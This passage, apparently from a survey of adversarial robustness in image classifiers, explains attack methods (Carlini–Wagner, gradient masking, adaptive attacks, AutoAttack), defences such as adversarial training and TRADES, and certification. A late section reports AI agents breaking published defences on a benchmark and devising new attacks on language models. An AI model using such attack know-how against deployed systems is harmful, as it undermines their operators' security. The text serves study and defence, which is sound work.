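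To see what *c* does, suppose the gap in scores is 1 and shrinks by 2 for each unit of L2 distance, so the boundary is at a distance of 0.5. Up to the boundary, the search minimizes $d^2 + c(1-2d)$, where *d* is the distance moved. This expression falls until *d* = *c*, so with *c* = 0.3 the search stops at 0.3 and fails. With *c* = 0.5 or more, it stops exactly at the boundary. In a real network, if *c* is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the wrong label at first and settles on a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest *c* that works. In one comparison they tried 20 values of *c* for each image, with 10,000 steps per value, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image. Mądry and colleagues used at most 20 steps in the comparison described earlier.

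Using scores instead of probabilities also matters because, when a classifier is confident, the probability of the target label barely changes with small changes in the image, then rises steeply near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of one probability-based objective rose from about one millionth at the original image to about one half at the adversarial one, so no single *c* suited the whole search. To keep pixel values valid, they write each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every *w*, so the optimiser can vary *w* freely.

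Their attack caused errors with much smaller perturbations than earlier attacks had needed. On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool, an earlier method, needed perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.85 to produce any wrong label, while theirs needed 0.17. Anyone who had relied on DeepFool would have thought the network five times as robust as it was. The smallest perturbation that works may be smaller still, since their search can also miss it.

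The distance from each image to its nearest error gives the classifier's robust accuracy at every budget, whereas projected gradient descent tests one budget at a time. For example, if three images have their nearest errors at 2, 5 and 12 levels, robust accuracy on them is two-thirds for a budget of 4 and one-third for a budget of 8.

### Rounding to whole levels

Saving an attacked image as an 8-bit file can undo the attack, because the file stores pixel values only as whole levels. If the best perturbation changes every value by 0.4 of a level, rounding restores the original image.

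Rounding also shifts each larger change by up to half a level. These errors are roughly random in direction, so they mostly cancel and would seldom undo an attack that had gone well past the decision boundary. But a search for the smallest change stops just beyond the boundary, which leaves almost no margin for these errors.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published attack tools, rounded the results to whole levels and tested them again. Fourteen of the tools succeeded less often after rounding. The table shows four that they ran with default settings on 100 ImageNet photographs.

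| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, in whole-level steps | 100% | 100% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 100% | 10% |

The tools did not all attack the same network, and Bu and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the tools. The last row also seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, who included rounding in their own tests and reported no failures. The results probably differ because Carlini and Wagner repaired any attack that rounding had spoiled, changing single pixel values by whole levels until it worked again. Bu and colleagues appear to have tested the tool's output without this repair.

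Rounding therefore weakens attacks that don't account for it, but offers little defence. Bu and colleagues built a black-box attack that searches only whole levels, and it succeeded on nearly every image. Rounding can slightly weaken even an attack with a large budget. In their tests on handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method lost 0.03% of its successes with a budget of 0.3, or 76.5 levels, and none with a budget of exactly 76 levels.

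An 8-bit image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, while a continuous search can also use the values in between. A classifier that withstands every continuous perturbation within a budget will therefore also withstand every perturbation within that budget that can be saved in such a file. But if an experiment never rounds the pixel values, some of the adversarial examples it finds may be impossible to save in an 8-bit file.

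### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025; still the current edition in December 2026) gives security specialists and machine-learning researchers a shared vocabulary for attacks. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it lists three broad goals an attacker may have: disrupting the service, making it give wrong outputs and extracting private information. Adversarial perturbations serve the second goal, which NIST calls an integrity violation. They are classed as evasion attacks (NISTAML.022) because the attacker alters the input to a finished model. Black-box evasion has its own entry, NISTAML.025. An attacker can also violate integrity by tampering with the training data or the model itself, which NIST calls poisoning.

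NIST uses "capability" for what the attacker controls, such as the training data, the test data or the source code. It counts the ability to query a model as a capability, while research papers usually list it under knowledge. It places gray-box attackers, who may know the model's design but not its parameters, between white-box and black-box attackers.

NIST's section on evasion covers imperceptible changes together with printed eyeglass frames and stickers on road signs, and it does not categorize attacks by the size of the perturbation. Two studies can have the same NIST label even though one tested perturbations of 8/255 and the other tested stickers, so the label alone is little evidence of what a system has withstood.

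### Whether real attackers need faint changes

The small-norm model has practical advantages. Anyone can check whether a perturbation is within 8/255, and two laboratories that use the same budget and dataset can compare results. Nobody has to relabel the altered images, on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the correct label unchanged. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post, suggests that these attacks became popular partly because they can be defined in one short equation and require no knowledge of a particular application.

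Carlini and colleagues call the small-perturbation threat model "highly limited" but defend it as a minimum. They consider it almost certain that a system that fails against small perturbations will also fail under more realistic threat models. This is hard to dispute when the attacker can edit the image file, since an attacker who can make any change that preserves the content can also make a tiny one. It is less clear when the attacker can only place objects in front of a camera and cannot control individual pixel values.

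Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that the model does not describe any attacker worth defending against. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from a given original, and found no compelling example. Attackers would often benefit from making an attack harder to notice, but they could succeed without doing so. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original it has to resemble. A thief using a fake face to unlock a stolen phone has no human observer to deceive.

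They apply the same reasoning to the stop sign, a common example in papers on defences. A vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every classifier. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. With an error rate of 5%, this takes 20 attempts on average. If a defence against small perturbations raises the error rate on unaltered pictures to 13%, as in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues, the attack takes about eight. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that such a defence should be assumed to make a system less secure unless its designers can show that attackers are confined to small changes.

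One test of how far small-norm robustness extends used the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could change the background in any way but had to leave the digit alone. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts. People could still read the digits in both cases.

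The available evidence on real attacks mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. In a study NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. But the sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, since the detector would not have marked it as uncertain. Pages with optimised perturbations would be more likely to fool it completely, and so to be missing from the sample.

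One possible counterexample has emerged since 2018. Some people perturb their own photographs to stop image generators from imitating them, and they want the perturbation to be faint so that the pictures still look normal. But even they can accept a little visible noise, and their target is a generator rather than a safety system.

Other replies accept much of the criticism and defend the research on different grounds. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack can test a system even if no attacker exists. If the system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas a deliberate search might find one. They also consider the gap between people and machines on altered images worth measuring in its own right.

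Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, disagrees with part of it in the paper itself. He argues that the ordinary error rate is a poor guide to security, because an attacker can exploit an error that is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, however rare it is among ordinary pictures. The right balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness would then depend on how often attackers appear. One defence of the time would reduce total errors only if attackers using a particular L-infinity attack were present more than 7.1% of the time.

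## How robust accuracy is measured and raised

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For a classifier *f* and *N* test images, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \delta\ \text{with}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack also counts as 0, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

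Nobody can test every perturbation of an image. With a budget of eight levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. An attack tries a tiny fraction of them and may miss one that the model misclassifies. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and adding another attack can only lower that bound or leave it unchanged.

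*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes a small demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The example network labels 46 of them correctly. Projected gradient descent reduces that to 29, and a version that adjusts its own step size reduces it to 27. Running a second version afterwards, with a different loss, reduces it to 26. Measured robust accuracy drops from 58% to 52% with no change to the network.

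A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. One network on the leaderboard classifies 32.64% of images correctly under attack and provably classifies at least 32.24% correctly under any allowed perturbation, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%.

### Gradient masking

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is zero or misleading, even when adversarial examples exist nearby. This is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that it explained the apparent success of most of the defences they examined from one conference.

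Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A very small change to a value almost never alters the rounded result, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. This makes the classifier seem robust, but an attacker can still change a value it receives by 16 levels by adding only three to the original, since 118 rounds to 112 and 121 rounds to 128. Photographs, unlike black-and-white digits, have many values this close to a rounding threshold.

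High confidence can also mask the gradient. If a network multiplies its scores of 3, 2 and −1 by 200, its predicted label stays the same, but the probability of the top class gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Against the rounding defence, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding step, but test each altered image on the complete system. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analyses showed to be ineffective.

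A simple check for masking is to run the attack with a very large budget. An attacker who can change every value by 128 levels can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier that gives this grey picture a single label is right for at most one of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes, so its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If the measured figure is higher, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

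The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows how much an estimate of robust accuracy can depend on the attack used. In each layer, the defence keeps only the *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient poorly predicts the loss even a short distance away. On RobustBench, a network with this defence has 79.28% clean accuracy and 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard tests. One run of a gradient attack plus 30 restarts of a gradient-free attack reduced its robust accuracy to 7.40%. The leaderboard also cites an adaptive attack that reduced robust accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

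### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

The standard test is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs the attacks in sequence, with no settings for the user to tune, and tries each one only on the images that the model still classified correctly after the earlier attacks.

1. The first attack is projected gradient descent on the usual loss. It halves its step size when progress stalls and returns to the best point found so far.
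2. The second uses the same search with a different loss, the lead of the correct class divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 3, 2 and −1 this is 1/4. Multiplying all the scores by 200 leaves it at 1/4, so the confidence trick no longer works.
3. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.

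Talluri writes that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with the suite and found that robust accuracy was often more than ten percentage points lower than the original papers had reported.

A fixed suite of attacks still can't cover every defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which classifiers may enter the leaderboard. A classifier must in general have non-zero gradients, and it must not use random numbers or run its own optimisation procedure while classifying. They argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. They also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each entry by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

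Corrections on the leaderboard suggest that AutoAttack is more reliable for conventional adversarially trained networks than for networks with unusual components. Extra attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of several conventional networks by at most 0.13 of a point. MeanSparse, which adds an operation that filters small variations out of a trained network's internal features, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% and lost first place. A network built around a differential equation fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers added perturbations made for the ordinary robust network on which it was based. A typical sign of masking is that perturbations made for another network work better than a direct attack.

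### Testing every budget

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead combine attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and keep the smallest one found for each image. If one attack succeeds with 5 levels on the first image and 9 on the second, and another succeeds with 7 and 6, the combined distances are 5 and 6. These distances give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget.

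When several attacks are combined, it is difficult to decide how much computing to give each one. Scionis and colleagues added whichever attack, or extra effort on an attack, most improved the average result for each pass through the network, up to a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They chose the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

At the standard L2 budgets, the largest combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks and lowered measured accuracy by 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet network, measured accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. At L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average, which suggests that the L-infinity figures in common use are close to the best that current attacks can do. But every attack in the new combinations relies on gradients, so they can't replace Square Attack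 or adaptive attacks when a defence masks its gradients.

Further attacks can only lower an estimate of robust accuracy, so a test that takes little compute is sometimes enough to reject a defence. In one comparison, a network's robust accuracy after 4,000 passes was already below another's after 12,000 at every L-infinity budget, so further testing of the first network could not have put it ahead.

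The curves also show that robustness under one norm is a poor guide to robustness under another. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first against L-infinity perturbations had 66.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% at an L1 budget of 12. Talluri cites a broader test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was lower than that of random guessing.

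### Adversarial training

Many defences try to detect altered images or clean them before classification. The most successful entries on the leaderboard instead rely on adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and 𝔼 for the average over training images. The inner part looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice, training repeats three steps:

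1. Take a small batch of training images and attack them with projected gradient descent, using the network as it currently is.
2. Calculate the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss, then attack a new batch using the updated network.

The attacks have to be generated anew during training because a network can learn to resist a fixed set of perturbations and remain vulnerable to new ones. With ten attack steps, each batch takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. The attacks may also miss the worst perturbation, in which case training reduces an underestimate of the worst-case loss.

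Adversarial training can favor a different linear classifier than ordinary training does. Suppose classifier A gives "cat" a lead of 1.0 over "dog" on a picture of a cat, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 40. Classifier B gives "cat" a lead of only 0.8, but its absolute weights add up to 10. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can reduce A's lead by 1.25, to −0.25, and B's by 0.31, to 0.49. Ordinary training favors A, because its loss on the unaltered picture is 0.31, compared with 0.37 for B. Adversarial training uses the loss on the attacked picture, which is 0.83 for A and 0.48 for B, so it favors B.

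### TRADES

An attacked classifier misclassifies some images it would get wrong anyway and others it would get right without the attack. RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The network therefore gets 12.9% of images wrong without an attack and another 43.1% wrong only under attack.

TRADES, a training method from 2019, gives each group its own term in the loss:

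$$J(x,\,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards the correct answer on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the network's probabilities before and after the attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when the two sets are equal. The weight β sets how much the second term counts.

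Suppose an attack changes the probabilities for cat, dog and ship from 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 to 0.40, 0.58 and 0.02. The divergence is

$$0.72\ln\tfrac{0.72}{0.40}+0.27\ln\tfrac{0.27}{0.58}+0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.02}\approx 0.21$$

If the picture shows a cat, the first term is 0.33, and with β = 3 the total is 0.96. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so without the first term the network could reduce it by being consistently wrong.

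The TRADES entry has the same architecture as the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower, at 84.92%, but its robust accuracy is higher, at 53.08%, because only 31.8% of images are classified correctly when clean and misclassified under attack.

Raising β is meant to trade clean accuracy for robustness, but it can lower both. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained one design with five values of β. Between β = 2 and β = 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.7%. Robust accuracy was highest at β = 3, at 71.3%.

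### Synthetic training images

The largest gains since TRADES have come with more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers now add millions of synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate them by gradually removing noise.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training data and tested each network against a 40-step projected gradient descent attack, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

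| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| Half | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| All | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Robust accuracy was 17 points higher for a network given no real photographs in this training than for one given only real photographs. The gap is probably unusually wide because both networks were vision transformers, which easily overfit small datasets. Still, the result supports Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robustness requires more data than accuracy does.

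The leaderboard shows the same pattern for WideResNets, which have long dominated it. The first number in a WideResNet's name is how many layers it has, and the second is how many times wider those layers are than in a basic design. These are the figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
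| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| No added images, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million synthetic images, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

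Three of these entries use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16. From the first to the last of the three, robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points and clean accuracy by 8.0. Other details of training also changed, so the data may not account for all of the gain. But image quality evidently matters as well as quantity, since training with 50 million better images was associated with higher accuracy than training with 100 million older ones.

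The 2024 network in the last row has the best result on the leaderboard, but attacks still make it misclassify 20% of all images that it would otherwise get right. The study that introduced it also fitted scaling laws and tested people on the attacked images. Wu and colleagues report a higher result that the leaderboard does not list, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 passes through the data; with 2,000 passes, the same design reached 72.17% robust accuracy.

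*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models' internal representations of images as a training signal, in addition to the images they generate. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet.

These gains have taken years. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, which they regard as a toy problem, and that weak evaluations have often held it back.

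### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers usually test ImageNet defences with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the budget used for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) checked four adversarially trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images before comparing them with people.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 100-step attack | AutoAttack |
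|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Swin-L is a transformer that processes an image in small windows. Its 62.3% was measured on only 1,000 images, so the sampling error is about three points either way. The larger networks did better, but ResNet-101 also had a shorter and simpler training schedule, so size isn't the only difference.

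AutoAttack lowered every robust accuracy figure, by 4.3 points for ResNet-101 and 1.6 for Swin-L, so even 100 steps of projected gradient descent had missed some adversarial examples. The ImageNet figures are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 ones because the task and the perturbation budget both differ.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a new robust network with earlier robust ones, so they do not show how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered images (clean accuracy). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the robust networks' average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

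| Test | Robust networks | Below the best ordinary network | Below an ordinary network of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column better measures the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and sometimes far more data. For example, CoCa, the ordinary network in the ImageNet comparison, reached 91.0% accuracy after learning from billions of additional images. But about half of the design matches are approximate. When only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 shortfall drops to 14.0 points and the others change by about half a point or less. Many robust networks also trained on synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts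 lacked, which may hide part of the loss.

The averages include old networks, and the shortfall has shrunk. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 are 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. The leaderboard's top entry still gets 6.3% of these images wrong, nearly 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network in the comparison.

It is unclear whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. On the leaderboard, clean and robust accuracy have risen together, so part of the early loss evidently came from too little data or poor training. Yet when Bunzel matched 184 robust networks with comparable ordinary ones, only two of the robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their counterparts, each by 0.4 percentage points.

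Making a network more robust to small perturbations can also make it less robust to weather. In another demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network labelled 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, they say adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

### Ordinary training on web-scale data

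If more data helps adversarial training, enough data might make ordinary training robust too. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often six kinds of alteration, including geometric masks, pasted objects, fog and artistic styles, made a model mislabel an image it had classified correctly.

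The attack success rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. By the study's formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would cut the rate from about 36% to 23%. These effects overlap because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Careful selection of images seems to matter too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and two models trained on roughly 155 times as many images were slightly less robust.

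None of these tests measures robustness to changes of a few levels in pixel values, because the alterations were mostly plain to see, had no size limit and were made without using the models' gradients. The successful attacks on vision-language models at 4/255 suggest that large-scale training has not made models robust to faint perturbations.

### AI agents that break defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason weak defences can go unchallenged. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models could carry out these attacks. An AI agent receives a defence's paper and code and must produce altered images that defeat the defence.

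AutoAdvExBench narrowed more than 600,000 research papers to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours' effort, often because it needed obsolete software. The final set contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 cleaner versions of known defences from a self-study course.

The final version of the benchmark, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published later in 2025, gives these results.

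| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older Sonnet model on the exercises, but it broke more than twice the share of research defences. Untidy research code evidently caused much of the difficulty. In the first version of the benchmark, giving an agent a paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not significantly improve its results.

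The agent broke 37% of the defences, but the other 63% may still be unsound, because a failed attack does not prove that a defence works, whether an agent or a person runs it. A successful attack does not always settle whether the published method fails either, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes used simplified versions or imperfect settings. They also left out most variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. The results are therefore better evidence about the variety of published defences than about the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

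The agents in that table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do more than apply known attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised new attack algorithms against language models and outperformed the best existing ones. It argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, be tested by such agents. For image classifiers, this would make adaptive attacks much easier to run. If a classifier kept a high robust accuracy under those attacks, a weak attack would be a less likely explanation for the result.

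## Proofs that no small change can alter a decision

Even if every attack on an image fails, a perturbation that fools the classifier may still exist. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the classifier's decision on that image.

For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line, since an attacker can reduce the top class's lead by at most the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Deep networks have no such simple formula, and most work on certificates tries to find a usable substitute.

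In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier can be robust without being certifiable, and the reverse. A network may resist every small change although nobody can prove it, so an image may still be safe when a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) finds no proof for it. A linear classifier can always be certified, but if its top score is only slightly ahead of the next, the certificate covers only tiny changes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a given size of change. It can be lower than robust accuracy for that size of change but never higher.

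### Interval bounds, relaxations and exact solvers

Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with the range of its possible values, then calculates a range for every later value in the network. For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. One neuron adds the inputs, the other subtracts the second input from the first, and both output zero if the result is negative. The lead of "cat" over "dog" is the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 0.5. Without an attack, the lead is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3.

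1. The inputs can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. The sum ranges from 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.
3. The difference ranges from 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the second neuron outputs between 0 and 0.3.
4. The lead is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1.

A negative lead would mean "dog", so this calculation gives no certificate. But the bound is too pessimistic because it combines two outputs that cannot occur together. The first neuron outputs 0.7 only if the first input is 0.4, and the second outputs 0.3 only if the same input is 0.6.

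A linear relaxation avoids much of this error by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If *z* is the difference before the cut-off at zero, the second neuron's output never exceeds the straight line 0.75*z* + 0.075 for any *z* between −0.1 and 0.3. Putting that line in place of the neuron shows that the lead is at least

$$0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 0.575$$

which is smallest at inputs of 0.4 and 0.3, where it equals 0.05. The answer is always "cat", so the image gets its certificate.

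An exact solver handles the second neuron's two states separately. When the neuron is on, the lead is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. When it is off, the lead is at least 0.3. The true minimum is therefore 0.1. But each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce more than a million cases. Exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every such problem. Current verifiers use linear relaxations to rule out most cases and split only the rest. An annual competition compares these verifiers on standard hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest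 round.

### Training a network to be provable

Adversarial training produces robust networks that are very hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10. It kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit.

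Certified training therefore makes provability part of the training objective. Interval bounds give an upper limit on the loss under any allowed perturbation, and training can reduce that limit directly. Surprisingly, networks trained with tighter relaxations usually have lower certified accuracy than those trained with interval bounds. One explanation is that the tighter bounds change abruptly as the parameters change, which makes them harder to optimise.

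Interval training on its own costs a lot of clean accuracy, so recent methods mix two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{interval}}$$

The first term is the loss on attacked images, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and the second is the interval bound, which overestimates it. As α falls, clean accuracy rises, while certified accuracy rises at first and then falls sharply. Melis and colleagues change the first term so that the network's output on an attacked image must match the probabilities that an adversarially trained network gives for the unaltered image.

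Their network for 8/255 has 53.7% clean accuracy, 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy. Only 0.9% of the test images are therefore classified correctly under attack but lack a proof. The leaderboard's best attack-tested network reaches 73.7%, and most of the gap exists because networks that are easy to verify are less accurate and less robust to begin with.

Progress at this budget has been slow. The provably robust network on RobustBench, which dates from 2020, has 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% certified accuracy. The 2026 network improves on these by only 9.0 and 3.6 points. SortNet, an earlier specialised design that limits how fast its outputs can change, still has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, at 40.4%.

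### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A network's Lipschitz constant, *L* (the most its scores can change per unit of L2 distance), also yields certificates. If the top class leads the runner-up by *M*, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can change the decision. With *L* = 1 and a lead of 0.5, that radius is 0.35. The calculation needs only one ordinary run of the network.

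The easy way to bound *L* for an ordinary network is to multiply the bounds of its layers. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the result is about a million, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful even if no actual image comes close to that worst case. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep *L* at 1 by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them, and they scaled this design to two billion parameters. Transformers are harder to certify because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

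### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates without examining the network. They add independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every channel value, classify many noisy copies of the image, and return the most common class. The certificate applies to this procedure, which they call the smoothed classifier, and not to the network itself.

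Suppose the network labels at least 99% of all possible noisy copies "cat". An attacker shifts the image by some distance in some direction, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the 1% of copies with other labels all lie at the far end of the cloud in that direction, beyond a flat boundary. Along any single direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, and 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations. The boundary is therefore 2.33σ from the original image. "Cat" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so the guaranteed L2 radius is

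$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

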